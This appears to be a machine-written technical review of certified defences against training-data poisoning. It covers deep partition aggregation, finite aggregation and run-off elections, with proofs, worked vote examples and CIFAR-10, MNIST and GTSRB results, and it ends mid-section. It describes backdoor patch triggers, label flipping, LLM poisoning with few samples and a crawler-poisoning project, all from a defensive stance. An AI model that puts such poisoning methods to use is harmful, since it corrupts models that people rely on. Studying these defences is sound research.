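# Finite aggregation and run-off elections: overlapping training sets and two-round voting for stronger poisoning certificates

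## Certified defence by voting over disjoint parts of the training data

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds, removes or alters training examples to change what a machine-learning model later predicts. The threat has grown as more training data is gathered in bulk from the open web, where nobody can check every item. For a given prediction, a certified defence computes a number of training samples and proves that no attacker who tampers with that many or fewer can change the prediction. The standard construction for general poisoning is deep partition aggregation (DPA), in which many models learn from separate parts of the data and then vote. Finite aggregation and run-off elections refine DPA and keep its basic argument.

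### Poisoning and the guarantee against it

Triggerless attacks try to make a model give wrong answers on certain ordinary inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data, such as a small black square on some images, and later adds the same pattern to an input to get a chosen answer. Other attackers try to damage models more generally. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, described a project that gives website owners links to faulty code, which they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect.

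An attacker may not need to poison much data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that a successful attack took roughly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of dataset size. This is a good reason to state an attacker's budget as a number of samples, as certified defences do, rather than as a percentage of the dataset.

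Most defences against poisoning are empirical. They filter suspicious samples or augment the data, and their designers test them against known attacks. In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) compared this work to a game of cat and mouse, because stronger attacks soon break each new defence. A certificate holds against every attack within a stated threat model, including attacks not yet devised.

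The threat model comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020). The attacker may insert or remove any training samples, up to a fixed total number, and inserted samples can have any content and any label. Each insertion or removal counts as one poison, so the size of an attack is the number of samples that are in either the clean or the poisoned training set but not both. Altering a sample counts as two poisons, because it removes the original and inserts a new version. The attacker may also know everything about the defence. For the same kind of certificate, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) specifies that the attacker knows the model architecture, the dataset, the order of training and the hyperparameters.

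DPA's certificate applies to a single input. It guarantees that the prediction for that input stays the same, but not that the prediction is correct. Levine and Feizi point out that earlier theoretical work mostly bounded a model's average accuracy, assuming that test data and clean training data come from the same distribution. DPA does not need this assumption.

The defender also does not need a clean dataset to compute a certificate. Distance between training sets is symmetric, so if an attacker has poisoned five samples, the clean set is within five changes of the poisoned one. A certificate for five poisoned samples, computed on the poisoned set, therefore proves that the clean set would have given the same prediction.

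### Splitting, training and voting

DPA has three steps. First, the defender chooses a number k and assigns each training sample to one of k subsets with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a sample into an integer. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide the sum by k and use the remainder as the subset number. With k = 50, an image whose pixels sum to 91,234 goes into subset 34. Pixel sums are far larger than k, so the remainders spread fairly evenly and the subsets are roughly equal in size.

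The rule that assigns each sample to a subset must depend on that sample alone. Suppose the defender instead put all the images in order and assigned the first to subset 1, the second to subset 2 and so on. Inserting a single image near the front would then move every later image to a different subset, so one poisoned image would affect all k models. If the rule hashes the sample's content, inserting or removing one sample leaves every other sample in its original subset.

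Next, the defender trains one base model on each subset independently. Finally, each base model classifies the test input, and the class with the most votes wins, even without a majority. If two classes tie, the one with the smaller index (its number in the list of classes) wins.

Training has to be deterministic, meaning that the same subset always produces the same model. Neural-network training ordinarily starts from random weights and reads the data in random order, so two runs on identical data can give models that disagree about an input. Votes could then change in subsets that the attacker never touched, and the number of poisoned samples would no longer limit the number of changed votes. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the samples within each subset before training and fix the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices.

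They train the model for each subset with a different random seed. When all the models shared a seed, their errors became more alike and the vote's accuracy on handwritten digits fell by about half a percentage point. They also fixed a small fault in the borrowed training code, which scaled the images with constants computed from the whole training set. A poisoned example anywhere in the data can shift any quantity computed this way, and so affect every model.

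### The certified radius

Let W be the number of votes for the winning class and R the number for some rival. Let t be 1 if the rival has the smaller index, so that it would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. The winner's margin over this rival is W − R − t, and the winner still wins as long as the margin is not negative.

Suppose the attacker uses r poisons. Each falls into one subset, so at most r subsets change. Because training is deterministic, the models trained on the other subsets are unchanged and cast the same votes. The winner can therefore lose at most r votes, and the rival can gain at most r. In the worst case the new margin is (W − r) − (R + r) − t, which is the old margin minus 2r. The prediction is safe from this rival if 2r is no greater than the old margin.

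The same must hold for every rival, so the smallest margin decides. The certified radius, the largest number of poisons for which the proof goes through, is half the smallest margin, rounded down:

r = ⌊(W − R − t) / 2⌋, with R and t taken from the strongest rival.

Suppose 50 models classify a photograph of a dog, and 24 vote for dog, 14 for cat, 7 for horse and 5 for other animals. Ties go to the class listed first, and cat is listed before dog, so dog's margin over cat is 24 − 14 − 1 = 9. Half of that, rounded down, gives a radius of 4. Four poisons could switch four votes from dog to cat, but dog would still win by 20 to 18. A fifth could make the count 19 to 19, and cat would win the tie. If the picture had shown a cat and the two counts were exchanged, the tie rule would have favoured the winner, giving a margin of 10 and a radius of 5.

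A radius of 4 covers any combination of four insertions and removals, but only two altered images, because altering an image can change the training data of two models. If someone brightens a few pixels of the image that summed to 91,234, so that the sum becomes 91,237, the image moves from subset 34 to subset 37, and both models' votes may change. Changing a label can affect only one model, because the pixel sum ignores labels and the image stays in its subset, but the change still counts as two poisons under the general threat model.

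The proof does not assume that the inputs are images or that the models are neural networks. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) adapts the construction to graphs, where the hash sorts connections between nodes as well as labels. Ghitu and Wicker apply it to language models, treating each possible next word fragment as a class.

There are other ways to divide the data, some of them older. Bagging trains each model on its own random sample of the training set, and several researchers have derived certificates from it. Those certificates are probabilistic, since the defender can only estimate how the vote would go over all possible random samples. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) compared published results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. DPA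 certified more than 46% of test images as correct against 10 poisons and about 34% against 20, with no chance of error. The randomised methods certified less than 40% and 25% respectively, with an error rate of 0.1%. The threat models differ slightly, but the gap is wide enough that later work has taken DPA as the baseline.

### The shared test bed and the choice of k

The refinements were tested using the setup from Levine and Feizi's experiments, which has three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits, ten classes), CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles, ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes). The base models are all Network-in-Network classifiers, a small convolutional design from 2013. Wang et al. and Rezaei et al. kept the architecture, the training settings and the following values of k. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results.

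| Dataset | Training images | k | Images per model (average) | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

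The vote is far more accurate than the individual models. A model trained on only 50 digits misclassifies almost a quarter of the test images, but the models make mistakes on different images and predict different wrong classes, so the right class usually still gets the most votes.

The usual measure of such a defence is the certified fraction, the share of test samples that the vote classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least a given number of poisons. (Levine and Feizi call this certified accuracy, a term Wang and colleagues use for a different quantity.) At zero poisons it equals ordinary accuracy, and it falls as the number of poisons rises. The median radius in the table is the number of poisons at which it falls to 50%. In Wang and colleagues' rerun of DPA on MNIST, the certified fraction was 92.11% at 100 poisons, 77.12% at 300 and 61.78% at 400.

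The guarantee is much stronger on MNIST, where it covers 448 poisons (about 0.75% of the training set), than on CIFAR-10, where it covers nine (less than 0.02%).

A larger k leaves each model with less data, which makes the models, and therefore the vote, less accurate. But it also makes larger vote margins possible. The radius is half a difference between vote counts, so with k models it can never exceed k/2. An ensemble of 50 models cannot certify a prediction against 26 poisons, even when all the models agree.

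On CIFAR-10, the better choice of k depends on the number of poisons. Wang and colleagues report that DPA certifies 46.44% of test images against 10 poisons with k = 50, and 44.31% with k = 250. Against 20 poisons, the larger ensemble does much better, certifying 34.01% compared with 19.36%. It still certifies 13.55% against 50 poisons, a number far above the maximum that the smaller ensemble can tolerate. The smaller k therefore suits a defender who expects only a handful of poisons, while the larger k is worth its loss of accuracy for one who expects dozens.

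On GTSRB, however, raising k from 50 to 100 leaves each model with an average of nine images per class and cuts its accuracy by more than half. The larger ensemble certifies 30.19% against 15 poisons, compared with 64.14% for the smaller one. It catches up only near the largest number of poisons the smaller ensemble can certify against, with 17.16% at 25 poisons compared with 14.27% at 24.

The loss of accuracy comes from training each base model on too little data, and it is smaller when the models need less data. Levine and Feizi showed this with a variant for attackers who can change labels but not images. Since the images can be trusted, all the base models can share features learned from the entire unlabelled training set, and only the labels need splitting. On CIFAR-10, raising k from 50 to 1,000 reduced the accuracy of the vote only from 90.89% to 89.02%, while the median certified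 radius rose from 25 label flips to 392.

On harder tasks, the training data can be split into fewer parts before accuracy suffers. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested DPA on a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A single model classified 52.53% of the test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 35.92% when the data was split among three models, which were also narrower to save computation, and to 18.29% with sixteen. Their rule of thumb for the largest practical k is the size of the dataset divided by the number of samples a model needs to come close to the desired accuracy. The rule is rough, but it takes little computation to apply because a few small models are enough to find the second number.

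### Where the guarantee is pessimistic

A certified radius is a lower bound, and often a loose one. The derivation assumes that each poison falls in a different subset, that the model trained on that subset had voted for the winner, and that this one sample is enough to switch its vote to the strongest rival. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because adding one photograph to a training set of a thousand will not usually change a model's prediction for a test image.

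Wang and Feizi measured how far practice departs from the assumption. They stamped a 16-by-16-pixel patch on 32 of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images and gave those images a false label. The patch then produced the false label on 70.27% of test images with a single model, and on 22.51% with DPA at k = 16, which can certify predictions against at most eight poisons. A single-pixel patch needed many more poisons. With 1,281, it succeeded 67.36% of the time against the single model and 0.35% against DPA. DPA gave less protection as the number of poisons grew, and with 384 images carrying the larger patch, the attack succeeded about as often against DPA as against the single model.

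Such tests can't rule out attacks that nobody has tried, but a proof is available for attacks that only flip labels. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) gave one in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. They used idealised networks of infinite width, whose response to changed labels follows a tractable formula. For each model, they calculated how many flips in its training subset it would take to move its vote to each other class, and then found the fewest flips that would overturn the ensemble's decision. On CIFAR-10, with just ten models, they certified a median of 219 label flips. The standard argument, which treats the models as black boxes, can certify at most five for any ensemble of ten.

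The gap closes as k grows. When the subsets are very small, a single flip really can change a vote, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues' certificate coincides with the standard one. Their result does not extend to inserted images or to ordinary training of deep networks, so proofs against general poisoning that work for any model still usually rely on the black-box assumption.

The certificate also assumes that every poison lands where it does the most harm, which is generous to the attacker. In the dog example, only 24 of the 50 models voted for the winner, and a poison in one of the other subsets does less harm or none. Wang and Feizi dispute the common belief that an attacker can easily steer a poison towards a chosen model by adjusting its pixel sum, and they propose a hash with randomly chosen weights that makes steering harder. With disjoint subsets, the certificate cannot be strengthened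 to reflect such obstacles, because a worst-case attacker targets only the models worth attacking. Finite aggregation limits that freedom by giving each small piece of data to several models at once.

Voting also discards information from models that choose a third class. In the example, 12 of the 50 models chose neither dog nor cat, so their votes add nothing to the margin. But each model also computes a score for every class, and most of these 12 may well rank dog above cat. Rezaei and colleagues call it wasteful to ignore these scores, and their run-off election has every model choose between the two leading classes. Ignoring the scores loses the most information when the base models are weak. On CIFAR-10 with k = 250, the average model classifies only 35% of test images correctly, and its wrong votes can be spread over nine other classes.

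The certified fraction is also pessimistic because it treats each test sample as if it had its own attacker with a full budget. Wang and colleagues give a simple example with two test samples, where the attacker has enough poisons to change either prediction but not both. Neither prediction has a certificate, so the certified fraction is 0%, even though any one poisoned training set would leave at least one prediction correct. The collective certified accuracy, which is a bound on accuracy over the whole test set, would be 50%.

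## How finite aggregation reuses training data across voters

In DPA, a worst-case attacker can aim every poison at a model that voted for the winner. Finite aggregation (FA), which Wang and colleagues presented at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives each small piece of training data to several models. An attacker who poisons a piece to reach one model that voted for the winner also reaches the others trained on it. Some of those may already have voted for the rival, so changing their votes would not help the attacker.

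### Splitting, spreading and voting

The defender chooses k, as in DPA, and a second number d, the spread degree. The training data first goes into k × d buckets. Wang and colleagues use DPA's pixel-sum hash with k × d as the divisor instead of k. With k = 50 and d = 16 there are 800 buckets, and the image whose pixels sum to 91,234 goes into bucket 34. On CIFAR-10 a bucket holds about 62 images on average.

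The defender then copies each bucket to d of the kd base models. A pseudo-random generator with a fixed seed draws d different shifts from 0 to kd − 1. Bucket j goes to the models numbered j plus each shift, wrapping around to 0 after the last model. For example, if there are 800 models and the 16 shifts include 5 and 780, bucket 34 goes to model 39, model 14 (34 + 780 − 800) and fourteen others. Every bucket uses the same shifts, so every model receives exactly d buckets. Model 39 also receives bucket 59, through the shift of 780.

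Finally, the defender trains one base model on each of the kd training subsets and predicts the class with the most votes. Deterministic training and ties follow the same rules as in DPA.

Each model trains on d of the kd buckets, which hold 1/k of the data on average. In the CIFAR-10 example that is about 1,000 images, the same as in DPA with k = 50. Each sample is used to train d of the kd models, which is also 1/k of the voters. Each model therefore has as much data to learn from as in DPA, and one poisoned sample can affect the same share of the votes. However, the number of models rises from 50 to 800. In the largest MNIST setting that Wang and colleagues tried, with k = 1,200 and d = 32, there are 38,400 models, and an average bucket holds fewer than two digits.

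When d = 1, there are k buckets and each goes to a single model. The one remaining shift only renumbers the models, so FA reduces to DPA.

The certificate is valid for any list of shifts, but a bad list makes it useless. Suppose the 16 shifts were 0, 50, 100 and so on up to 750. Each model would then receive all the buckets whose numbers have the same remainder when divided by 50, which together form one of DPA's original subsets. The 800 models would be 16 copies of DPA's 50, identical if they shared random seeds, and the models trained on any given bucket would always vote alike. With random shifts, two models share only 0.3 of a bucket on average. Two models that both receive bucket 34 usually share little else, so their votes can differ.

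### The certificate

A poisoned sample in one bucket can change only the d models trained on that bucket. For a given rival class, the worst case is that all d models vote for it. The winner's lead over the rival then shrinks by two votes for each model that had voted for the winner, since the winner loses a vote and the rival gains one. It shrinks by one vote for each model that had voted for a third class, and stays the same for each model that had already voted for the rival.

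Among the d models that receive a bucket, let w be the number that voted for the winner, v the number that voted for the rival and u the number that voted for other classes. The most that a poison in this bucket can take off the margin is

2w + u = d + w − v,

where the two sides are equal because w + v + u = d. Rezaei and colleagues call this number the bucket's poisoning power. Wang and colleagues state the same quantity in shares of the vote instead of whole votes.

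To check a budget of r poisons, the defender computes the power of every bucket against the rival and adds up the r largest. The prediction is safe from that rival if

sum of the r largest powers ≤ W − R − t.

The right-hand side is the margin, as in DPA, but with votes counted over all kd models. The certified radius is the largest r that satisfies the inequality for every rival class.

In DPA, testing the rival with the smallest margin is enough. That shortcut can fail in FA because the powers also depend on which rival is tested. A class slightly behind the runner-up can be more dangerous if few of its voters share buckets with the winner's voters, since the poisons that take the most votes from the winner then also add the most votes to that class.

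For the photograph of a dog, 24 of DPA's 50 models voted dog and 14 voted cat. If 800 FA models voted in the same proportions, dog would have 384 votes and cat 224. Cat is listed first and would win a tie, so dog's margin is 384 − 224 − 1 = 159. If ten of the 16 models that receive bucket 34 voted dog, three voted cat and three voted horse, the bucket's power is 16 + 10 − 3 = 23. If at least six other buckets have the same power and none has more, six poisons can reduce the margin by at most 138, but seven could reduce it by 161. The radius against cat is therefore 6, compared with 4 in DPA.

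Rezaei and colleagues compute the same thing with a short loop that sorts the powers, subtracts them from the winner's lead one at a time, largest first, and counts the steps until the lead is gone. The count is the smallest number of poisons that might let the rival win, so it is one more than the radius. This takes very little time compared with training, since each rival requires only one sort and 16 votes for each of 800 buckets.

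### Why the bound holds

Suppose an attacker uses at most r poisons. The hash assigns each sample independently of the others, so the poisons affect at most r buckets. The proof assumes that a single poison can change the vote of every model trained on its bucket, so additional poisons in the same bucket do not weaken the guarantee. A model that uses none of the poisoned buckets has the same training subset as before the attack, and because training is deterministic, it casts the same vote.

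The proof assumes that the attacker fully controls the remaining models. Before the attack, each model contributed +1 to W − R if it voted for the winner, −1 if it voted for the rival and 0 otherwise. The attacker's best option is to make every contribution −1, so the losses are 2, 0 and 1 respectively. The new value of W − R is at least the old value minus the sum of these losses over the affected models.

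The next step adds the buckets' effects together by replacing the sum over affected models with a sum over poisoned buckets, where each bucket contributes the losses of all d of its models. The two sums are equal if no model received more than one poisoned bucket. If a model received two, its loss is counted twice, but no loss is negative, so this can only overstate the attack's effect and the bound remains valid. The proof is loose only because of this double counting and because it assumes the attacker fully controls every affected model. Exact methods based on integer programming remove the looseness from double counting.

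The defender does not know which r buckets an attacker will choose, but their total power cannot exceed that of the r buckets with the greatest powers. If that largest total is no larger than the margin, W − R − t is still zero or more after the attack, so the rival has not overtaken the winner. If this is true of every rival, the prediction cannot have changed.

Altering an image still counts as two poisons. If the change moves the image from bucket 34 to bucket 37, sixteen models no longer train on the old version and sixteen now train on the new one, so the certificate includes the power of both buckets.

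The argument does not require the buckets to hold training samples. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applies it to input features, such as the pixels of an image. The method splits the features into disjoint sets, gives each set to several models and uses Wang and colleagues' bound unchanged. The resulting certificate covers attacks that alter up to a certain number of features, in the training data or in the test input.

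### Six voters and twelve

Wang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a picture of a cat. Six DPA models vote on it, three for cat and one each for dog, deer and bird. A single poison can turn a cat vote into a dog vote. Cat and dog then tie at two votes each, and the tie rule decides the prediction.

In the FA version, twelve models vote in the same proportions, with six votes for cat and two each for dog, deer and bird. Each bucket goes to two neighbouring models, so d = 2, and neighbouring models never vote for the same class. For example, the models could form a ring and vote cat, dog, cat, deer, cat, bird, and then the same six again. Each bucket would then go to one model that votes for cat and one that votes for another class.

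| Votes of the two models that receive the bucket | Buckets of this kind | Power in favour of dog | Cat and dog votes after the worst poison | Remaining margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 4 | 2 | 5 and 3 | 2 |
| Cat and deer | 4 | 3 | 5 and 4 | 1 |
| Cat and bird | 4 | 3 | 5 and 4 | 1 |

Cat starts four votes ahead of dog. The most damaging poison removes one cat vote and adds two dog votes, which leaves cat ahead by one. One poison thus reduces the FA winner's margin by a quarter of all votes, compared with a third of all votes for the DPA winner.

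Suppose the list of classes puts bird before cat, so that bird would win a tie. DPA then has a radius of 0, while FA certifies the prediction against one poison. In DPA, cat's margin over bird is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, half of which rounds down to 0. In FA, the margin is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, and the most powerful bucket in bird's favour has a power of 3, so the radius against bird is at least 1. The radius against dog and deer is also 1. FA cannot certify the prediction against two poisons, because dog wins by six votes to four if the attacker poisons one bucket that feeds a cat voter and a deer voter and another that feeds a different cat voter and a bird voter.

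This is one of only two arrangements, out of 924 ways to place six cat votes in a ring of twelve, in which no two cat votes are adjacent. In all the others, some bucket reaches two cat voters and has a power of 4, so one poisoned sample can bring dog level with cat. A spread degree of 2 therefore offers little protection when the winner has half the votes.

### Larger spread degrees

Buckets that reach only the winner's voters become rare as d grows. If half the models vote for the winner, independently of one another, a bucket has a one in four chance of reaching only the winner's voters when d = 2. The chance falls to one in 65,536 when d = 16, so with 800 buckets there would probably be none. Real votes are not quite independent, because the models a bucket reaches share some training data, but such buckets still become rarer as d grows.

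There is a limit to this, which follows from averaging. Let δ be the winner's lead over the rival as a share of all the votes. Every model appears in exactly d buckets, and from this it follows that the average power of a bucket is d(1 + δ). The r most powerful buckets cannot have less than the average, so the FA certificate can never give a radius above

kδ / (1 + δ).

DPA's radius is about kδ / 2. For the photograph of the dog, where k = 50 and δ = 0.2, DPA's formula gives 5 before the tie rule subtracts 1, and the limit for FA is 8. FA can reach that limit only if the worst buckets have almost the same mix of votes as the whole ensemble. The ratio of FA's expression to DPA's is 2 / (1 + δ). The possible improvement is therefore largest for close votes, where the radius can at most double, and is zero for a unanimous vote.

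Wang and colleagues also consider the case where d is infinite, which they call infinite aggregation. If the hash functions are random, each sample then goes into a given training subset with probability 1/k, independently of the other samples. The prediction is the class that a model trained on such a subset is most likely to choose. This classifier is the same as one form of bagging, so increasing the spread degree moves the method from DPA towards a randomised one.

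The certificate also applies in the infinite case, with single samples in place of buckets. The power of a sample that the attacker removes depends on how the models that saw it voted. No model has seen an inserted sample, so the proof uses the vote of the whole ensemble, and each poison reduces the margin by (1 + δ)/k of the vote, which is the average power from the limit above. Earlier certificates for bagging used only the margin and ignored which samples contributed to which votes.

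Nobody can compute the infinite vote exactly, because the number of possible training subsets grows exponentially with dataset size. The randomised methods therefore estimate it, and Wang and colleagues point out that the small chance of error in these estimates adds up as a deployed system handles more inputs. FA instead trains a finite, fixed set of models and certifies their vote, so it has no estimation error.

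### The same votes, and separately trained models

A simpler certificate for overlapping subsets would subtract two votes from the margin for every affected model, regardless of that model's original vote. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* proves a bound of this kind. Its theorem allows data to go to several models and requires the number of poisons times the number of models each one reaches to be at most half the margin. In the paper's experiments, each edge or label goes to only one model, so the simplification does not weaken the certificate there.

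For overlapping subsets, the simpler rule can give a much weaker certificate. No bucket has a power above 2d, so the r largest powers add up to at most 2dr, the total the simpler rule always uses. For a given set of votes, FA's certificate is therefore at least as strong. The two are equal when the r most powerful buckets reach only the winner's voters. In the toy example, the simpler rule allows for a loss of four votes from one poison, more than cat's margin of 3 over bird, so it certifies nothing.

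The 800 votes on the photograph of the dog give a margin of 159. The simpler rule subtracts 32 votes from the margin for each poison, so it certifies the prediction against four poisons but not five, which would subtract 160. FA certifies it against five if even one vote in the five most powerful buckets is for something other than dog.

Suppose a DPA ensemble of k models and an FA ensemble of kd models split their votes among the classes in the same proportions. Even the simpler rule then gives FA a radius at least as large as DPA's, because the margin and the amount by which each poison is assumed to reduce it both grow by a factor of d. The tie rule still subtracts only one vote, which matters less among 800 votes than among 50. FA's own certificate gives a radius at least as large as the simpler rule's.

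But the two ensembles may vote in different proportions, because their models learn from different training subsets. With random shifts, there may be no FA model trained on the same data as a DPA model. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that the base models would be about equally accurate, since their subsets are the same size and built in a similar way. Their measurements mostly support this. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, the average accuracy of a base model was 56.15% in DPA and 56.27% in FA with d = 32. On GTSRB with k = 50, it was 74.47% in DPA and 73.09% in FA with d = 16, a small loss but enough to matter when the gain in certified fraction is also small.

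Even if DPA and FA models were equally accurate on average, FA could have the weaker certificate for a particular input, because a certificate depends on the votes for that input. Suppose all 50 DPA models vote dog. With the tie rule against it, dog has a margin of 49 and a radius of 24. Now suppose that 784 of 800 separately trained FA models vote dog and 16 vote cat. Under the same tie rule, dog's margin over cat is 767. The 16 dissenting models receive at most 256 different buckets, so at least 544 buckets reach only dog voters, and poisoning any one of these can lower the margin by the full 32. Poisoning 24 of them could lower it by 768, one more than the margin, so with only 2% of its models dissenting, FA has a radius of 23, one less than DPA's.

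So the inequality proves that FA gives a stronger certificate for a given set of votes, but not that it certifies more of a test set than a separately trained DPA ensemble. In the published results, FA usually does certify more, with a few exceptions. To separate the effect of the certificate from that of training different models, Wang and colleagues also applied both ways of bounding a poison's influence on the vote to the same kd models, where any difference must come from the certificate.

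## How much finite aggregation gains, and when the gain disappears

Wang and colleagues tested FA on Levine and Feizi's three datasets. For each k, they trained one DPA ensemble and several FA ensembles with spread degrees up to 32 (up to 16 for CIFAR-10 with k = 250). The evidence therefore comes from small images and fairly weak base models. Wang and Feizi later tested DPA on ImageNet, but not FA.

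### Gains in certified fraction

Finite aggregation's largest gains over DPA were 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, all with d = 32. For each setting, the table gives certified fractions at the number of poisons where the gain was largest. The exception is GTSRB with k = 50, which gained more at 24 poisons for a separate reason explained below.

| Dataset | k | Poisons | DPA | FA, d = 8 | FA, d = 16 | FA, d = 32 |
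|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 300 | 77.12% | 77.31% | 78.91% | 80.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 46.44% | 47.40% | 48.85% | 50.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 20 | 34.01% | 36.05% | 37.56% | not tested |
| GTSRB | 50 | 15 | 64.14% | 63.33% | 63.77% | 66.32% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 15 | 30.19% | 32.36% | 33.95% | 34.96% |

Without poisoning, every FA ensemble's accuracy was within half a point of DPA's. The largest loss in base-model accuracy was 1.4 points, on GTSRB with k = 50 and d = 16.

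Small spread degrees sometimes brought little or no gain. On CIFAR-10 with k = 250 and d = 3, the certified fraction changed by −0.30 to +0.21 points, although FA trained three times as many models. On GTSRB with k = 50 and d = 8, FA certified 0.81 points less than DPA against 15 poisons.

Each of these figures comes from one trained ensemble, so some of the differences are chance. Rezaei and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with k = 50, training DPA 16 times and FA (d = 16) four times. The standard deviation of the certified fraction between runs was 0.20 to 0.26 points for up to 15 poisons, so differences of half a point or less between two single runs mean little. On average, FA gained 1.58 points at 5 poisons, 2.04 at 10 and 0.84 at 15. The gains in the original single runs were 2.48, 2.41 and 1.15, so the improvement is real but somewhat smaller than those runs suggested.

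### Gains in certified radius

To isolate the effect of the certificate, Wang and colleagues computed every radius twice on the same FA models, once with FA's certificate and once with the simpler two-vote rule. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, FA's certificate gave a larger radius for 37.92% of test images, by an average of 1.18 poisons. Averaged over the whole test set, the gain is about 0.45 poisons per image. On MNIST with d = 32, the radius was larger for 58.01% of test images, by an average of 17.91 poisons, which is a gain of about 10.4 per image over the whole test set.

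The same multiplication gives the average gain for the other settings, in poisons per test image:

| Dataset | k | d = 8 | d = 16 | d = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 1.09 | 4.47 | 10.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 0.63 | 1.62 | not tested |
| GTSRB | 50 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 1.13 |

These improvements are modest. If we interpolate between the published certified fractions and count misclassified images as zero, DPA's average radius is about 390 on MNIST and about 9 on CIFAR-10 with k = 50, so the gains at d = 32 are about 3% and 5%. For the larger k on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the best gains are closer to 10%.

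The certified fractions also reflect the change of models. An image with a radius of 7 counts towards the certified fraction at every number of poisons from 1 to 7, so summing the changes in certified fraction over all numbers of poisons gives the change in average radius. For CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, interpolation gives a change of about 0.5 poisons, close to the 0.45 from the certificate alone. For MNIST with d = 32, it gives only about 7, compared with 10.4 from the certificate alone.

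Slightly weaker base models can account for the missing three poisons on MNIST. Their average accuracy fell from 76.92% in DPA to 76.54% in FA, which is equivalent to moving 4.6 of 1,200 votes away from the correct class. The radius falls by 2.3 if those votes scatter among minor classes and by 4.6 if they all go to the strongest rival.

### Unanimous voters save nothing

Compared with the simpler rule's charge of two votes per model, FA saves, per model,

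1 − (winner's share) + (rival's share),

with both shares taken among the d models that receive the poisoned bucket. For the bucket in which ten of 16 models voted dog and three voted cat, the saving is 1 − 0.625 + 0.1875 = 0.5625, or nine votes for the whole bucket. If all 16 had voted dog, the saving would have been zero.

The certificate assumes that the attacker poisons the most damaging buckets, so FA improves a radius only if the attacker runs out of buckets that reach only models that voted for the winning class. If the models vote independently and the winning class has a share p of the votes, there are about kd × p^d such buckets.

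With d = 3 and k = 250, there are 750 buckets. If the winner has half the votes, about 94 buckets are fully effective for the attacker, meaning that each reaches three of the winner's voters. The winner's lead is then at most half the votes, so the simpler rule gives a radius of at most 62, and the attacker has more fully effective buckets than that. In the experiment, only 0.33% of test images gained any radius with d = 3. With d = 16, the expected number of fully effective buckets is below one, and half of all test images gained radius.

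A larger spread degree d extends the saving to clearer wins, but not to near-unanimous ones. If we assume independence as before, and no rival has many votes, the saving stops when the winner has about two thirds of the votes for d = 8, four fifths for d = 16 and seven eighths for d = 32. These thresholds do not depend on k, because the number of fully effective buckets and the radius both grow in proportion to k. The actual thresholds are lower, because real models that share a bucket agree more often than independent ones would.

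### Large numbers of poisons

Only predictions with a large lead can survive many poisons, and a large lead means that few voters disagree. On MNIST, DPA can certify a prediction against 300 poisons if the winner leads by half of all the votes. By the averaging limit from the previous section, FA needs a lead of at least one third. At 500 poisons, DPA needs a lead of 83% and FA at least 71%, and at 600 both need a unanimous vote. FA mostly can't achieve even these smaller reductions in the required lead, because a winner with an 83% lead has around 86% of the votes, which is close to the point at which FA with d = 32 gains nothing over DPA.

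Wang and colleagues' MNIST results stop at 400 poisons, where FA with d = 32 was still 2.56 points ahead of DPA. Rezaei and colleagues extended the comparison to 500 poisons. At 500 poisons, DPA certified 32.42% of test images, FA with d = 16 certified 31.97%, and FA with d = 32 certified only 31.09%, despite using 38,400 models to DPA's 1,200.

The loss probably comes from the small drop in the accuracy of the base models. The certificate cannot have caused the loss, because on any given set of votes it is at least as strong as the simpler rule. Between 400 and 500 poisons, DPA's certified fraction falls by about 0.29 points per poison. Reducing the certified radius by 2.3 to 4.6 poisons would therefore lower that fraction by 0.7 to 1.3 points, and the observed loss with d = 32 was 1.33 points. This calculation assumes the drop in accuracy is spread evenly over the test images. Nobody has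 published repeated MNIST runs that would show how much of the loss is chance.

The GTSRB results with k = 50 fit the same explanation. The base models were least accurate with d = 16, and FA with that setting certified less than DPA, while FA with d = 32 certified slightly more. Against 20 poisons, DPA certified 49.12%, FA with d = 16 certified 47.52% and FA with d = 32 certified 49.68%. Against 22 poisons, the figures were 37.73%, 35.54% and 38.31%, respectively.

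### Fewer ties

The order changes again at 24 poisons on GTSRB with k = 50, where DPA certified 14.27% of test images and FA certified 16.83% with d = 8, 15.42% with d = 16 and 17.61% with d = 32. Wang and colleagues attribute this extra gain to fewer ties.

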